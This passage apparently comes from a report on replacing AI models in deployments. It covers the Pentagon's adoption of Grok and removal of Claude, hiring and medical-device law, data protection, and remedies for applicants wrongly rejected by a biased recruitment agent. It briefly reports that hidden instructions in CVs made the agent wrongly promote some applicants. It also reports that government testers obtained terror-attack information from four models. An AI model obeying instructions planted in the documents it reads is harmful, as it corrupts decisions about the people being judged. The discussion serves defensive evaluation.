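The agencies replied in general terms. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, said the agency had put xAI's models through a comprehensive internal review and followed its procedures. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok. According to Particle News, which summarises other outlets' reports, GSA's head took his concerns to the White House, and the White House chief of staff then called xAI. The company replied that the government has a separate platform and that safety fixes were under way.

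If the government's version really is different, the GSA team's results may not apply to it. Only a test of that version could show whether they do. In a letter, Senator Warren's office asked Hegseth how the Pentagon planned to deal with the risks.

Grok's position in the Pentagon has since grown stronger. On 31 August 2026 the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, a platform intended for more than 3 million people, as Vincent reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Both models are cleared at Impact Level 5 to handle sensitive unclassified data. But that clearance concerns the security of the systems that store and process the data, so it doesn't address GSA's finding about which requests Grok will comply with.

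It is less clear whether civilian agencies use Grok. In September Musk shared a post saying that Grok helps power America.gov, a new government AI site, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok is now powering America.gov, the U.S. government's new AI hub* (2026). That is weak evidence without an agency's confirmation. USAi began charging agencies the same month, and FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) doesn't mention Grok in its description of the paid service.

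Choosing another model wouldn't have removed every risk. In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and obtained from each of them information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). This doesn't show that the four fail equally often, so a buyer still needs each model's failure rate.

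The sentence from GSA's report that reached the press gives no failure rate and doesn't compare Grok with other models. An official who wants to use Grok can agree with it and reply that the deployment will have guards. A failure rate measured in the planned configuration, alongside a limit set in advance, would be much harder to dismiss.

### How long the Pentagon took to replace Claude

While the Pentagon was bringing in Grok, it was removing Claude because of a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic wouldn't let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon insisted on being allowed all lawful uses. The case gives no evidence that Claude was unsafe or that its replacements are safer, but it does show how long a large organisation can take to change models, even under orders.

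The dates below come from Fortune (2026), from the court opinion described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) and from the BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

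| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders its removal within 180 days |
| 2 September | The 180 days end |
| 10 September | A senior Pentagon official says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

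The removal took about seven months from the March order and finished roughly a month late, but it was still faster than some people had expected. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, the head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for military use could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon had begun arranging access to other models in February, which probably helped.

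Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that changing the model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Reuters reported that Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software because Maven, its military intelligence and targeting platform, used many prompts and workflows that people had built with Claude Code. Developers also stood to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to doing such searches by hand in Excel.

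Some staff also delayed the change because they preferred Claude, and the information chief of one agency planned to go slowly, hoping for a settlement. The seven months therefore include both the technical work and delays caused by resistance to the change.

It isn't clear whether the military ended up with better tools. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. A contractor quoted by Reuters in March called Claude the best and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither cited a controlled test, and Michael had an interest in defending the switch.

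Another official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government platform's lack of API access, agents and email integration. That complaint is about the harness, and a different model wouldn't fix it.

In August a district judge ruled against the Pentagon's actions, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. If Claude were allowed again, anyone who had deleted their old prompts and tests would have to rebuild them.

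The recruitment employer has one agent and needs no military certification, so it should be able to switch models much faster than the Pentagon. It still has to rebuild the prompts, repeat the tests and retrain the recruiters. The Pentagon's experience suggests that retraining deserves more time than engineers tend to give it.

### Legal duties that a new model can trigger

In several fields, changing the model means repeating an assessment that the old one has already passed.

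**Hiring in the European Union.** The EU AI Act treats systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. The provider must assess such a system before putting it into service, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

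Those requirements cover accuracy, robustness and the handling of bias, so an unplanned change of model will often count. It may not count if the provider's original assessment described the change and how the provider would test it. For hiring tools, the provider carries out the assessment without needing an outside body.

An employer that built its own agent is probably both the provider and the deployer. One that bought an agent and then changed the model without the seller's involvement could become the provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties.

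The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, and the EU's "digital omnibus" on AI moves it to 2 December 2027. The employer should check the current text before relying on either date. Under Article 111, most private systems already in service before the start date stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Changing an older agent's model could therefore bring it under those rules.

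New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

The law doesn't list a model change as a trigger for a new audit. But an audit of model 1's decisions contains no evidence about model 2's, so relying on it would be hard to defend. The city's rules normally require data from the tool's real use but allow test data when there is too little of it, as there is for an agent with a new model.

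Local Law 144 also sets no minimum score, so the recruitment agent could score 0.68, publish that figure and comply, yet still break laws against discrimination. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois law has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks covered by its supervisory statement SS1/23 to have their models validated by people independent of those who built them, and to put material changes through the same controls. A bank that replaced the model in a lending agent would therefore have to show its validators new evidence, even if the harness stayed the same. American regulators set out similar expectations in 2011 in their SR 11-7 guidance, but they have been revising their approach, so an American bank should check whether the current guidance covers generative models.

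**Medical devices.** In the United States, the maker of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness (21 CFR 807.81). The Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI devices skip some of these clearances if they have a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks, and the agency reviews it together with the device. This works well for retraining the same model, but a future model from a different developer would be much harder to describe in enough detail beforehand.

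On 11 December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, which requires federal agencies to write two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, into contracts for language models. Agencies must also obtain basic documentation from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that buys a replacement model therefore has to negotiate these terms for it.

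The July 2025 executive order behind the memo also requires contracts to make the vendor pay to decommission its model if the vendor breaks the principles and doesn't correct the problem in a reasonable time. An agency that leaves a vendor for any other reason can't rely on that clause.

"Unbiased" in the memo mainly concerns political slant, so a vendor's compliance is weak evidence of how its model ranks job applicants. GSA has drafted its own contract clause on AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of it, partly out of concern that it might exclude open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Excluding open-source AI would rule out a whole class of possible replacements.

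### Contracts, data and lost work

The employer should read both providers' contracts before it sets a date for the switch. The old contract may include a minimum spend or a notice period. The new one may forbid the employer's intended use or require a person to review employment decisions. The Pentagon chose its model based on terms of use, and the employer might have to do the same.

Switching to a new provider also sends applicants' data to a new company. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer needs a processing contract with that company and a legal basis for sending data outside the European Economic Area. The employer should check where the exact model runs, because a provider may offer its newest model in fewer regions than its older ones. It should also review any data protection impact assessment it has already carried out.

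A recruitment agency that handles CVs on behalf of other employers also needs its clients' authorisation to pass the data to a new subcontractor. A client that has given general authorisation in its contract still has the right to object. An agency with many clients should allow time for this.

An employer that switches from one closed model to another can't transfer the fine-tuned weights, but it can reuse the training examples if it kept them. Those examples may reproduce the old fault. For instance, examples built from model 1's past rankings would train model 2 to produce the same gap between groups.

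Recruiters have also learned how the old model behaves, such as which kinds of CV it tends to misread. They will look for the same errors in the new model's output and may miss different ones. A short session on real cases that the two models handled differently would probably teach them more than a general course on AI.

### People attached to the old model

Some users experience a change of model as a loss. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested, and some described GPT-4o as a friend or companion. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

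OpenAI handled the final retirement differently, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but on a service with 100 million daily users that would be 100,000 people. Two weeks is also short notice for someone who has talked to the same model every day for a year.

People may have missed GPT-4o partly for its sycophancy, the fault OpenAI was trying to remove. Their attachment means the change could distress them, though it doesn't show that the old model was better for them.

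An operator whose agent talks to people about their lives should announce the date of the switch early, explain what will change, let users save their conversations and offer a human contact to anyone upset by the change. It could also let users try the new model while the old one is still available, unless the old one is too dangerous to keep running. Applicants never talk to the recruitment agent, so replacing its model raises none of these problems for them.

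### Applicants the old model has already judged

A new model does nothing for the people the old one rejected. The employer first has to estimate how many there are. In its last audit, the agent advanced 84 of 1,000 CVs only with the signs of group A and 38 only with the signs of group B. Suppose that 2,000 of its 8,000 yearly applicants belong to group B (these numbers are invented). There are two ways to count those affected:

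- The gap of 4.6 points means that group B lost about 92 places a year overall.
- The 84 CVs mean that about 168 people in group B lost a place that they would have had with the signs of group A. About 76 others gained one.

The overall figure can describe the harm to the group, but the 76 applicants who gained a place don't make up for the harm to the 168 who lost one. Some of the 168 would have lost their place by chance between two identical runs, so 168 is an upper estimate. The audit measures how often the outcome changes, so it can't identify which real applicants would have advanced.

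The employer therefore has to look at the applications again. About 1,500 of the 2,000 people in group B were rejected, and at five minutes each a recruiter could reread their CVs in about 126 hours, but rereading only one group's CVs could itself be unlawful discrimination in some countries. Rereading all of the roughly 5,800 rejected applications would take about 480 hours. A faster method that treats everyone alike is to reread every application that fell just short of the shortlist, where a small bias is most likely to have changed the result.

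Recruiters should do this without seeing the old rankings. Model 2 could help set the order in which they read the CVs, but it shouldn't decide the outcome, because it hasn't yet passed the fairness test.

If the vacancy is still open, the employer can let the applicant rejoin the process. If somebody else has the job, the employer can invite the applicant to interview for the next suitable one. It should take legal advice on what to tell applicants and whether it owes compensation, but this shouldn't delay it, since the time limits for legal claims may already be running.

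The hidden instructions harmed fewer people. At eight attempts a year and a success rate of 24%, the agent wrongly promoted about two applicants, each of whom may have taken someone's place on a shortlist. The employer can search its stored CVs for hidden text and review each vacancy where it finds any.

An employer that deletes the old agent's logs when it switches models could destroy both the applicants' evidence and its own. US federal rules require most larger private employers to keep application records for at least a year, and for longer once someone has filed a charge of discrimination. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years.

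In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for human review and contest the result. If a recruiter approves every ranking without reading the CVs, the decision may still count as solely automated.

### When many deployers choose the same model

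If one model is clearly the most resistant to attack, a careful adviser will recommend it to every client. Each recommendation may be right for that client, but together they can create a new risk.

Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which shortlists 30% of applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If all ten use the same model in the same way and it always gives the same result, the chance is 70%. For real employers, the chance is somewhere in between, because their adverts, prompts and other applicants differ. Bone and colleagues found substantial agreement even among ten models from ten developers, so using different models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

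Attackers also benefit when many employers use the same model, because a hidden text that beats it would work on many employers' agents. That makes it more worthwhile to search for one. But spreading employers across weaker models wouldn't protect them much, because attacks that beat the strongest models usually beat the weaker ones too. For resistance to attack, the stronger model is still the better choice for most employers.

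Losing access is a stronger reason to keep a second model ready. The export controls on Fable 5 left every customer without the model from 12 June to 1 July 2026, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. An employer with 40 vacancies a year would have had no ranking agent for about two of them during those 19 days. Michael, who favoured removing Claude from the Pentagon, also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

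The second model has to pass the same tests as the first, or the employer will have a fallback it already knows is worse. This roughly doubles the testing. For a small employer, recruiters who can still rank applicants by hand may be a cheaper backup.

A single employer can do little about ten others using the same model, and none of them gains by choosing a worse one. But a large buyer such as GSA could compare the models that different agencies use for similar decisions and check whether the same people keep being turned down. Regulators could ask companies that sell hiring software for the same information, since those companies' customers may not know that they share a model.
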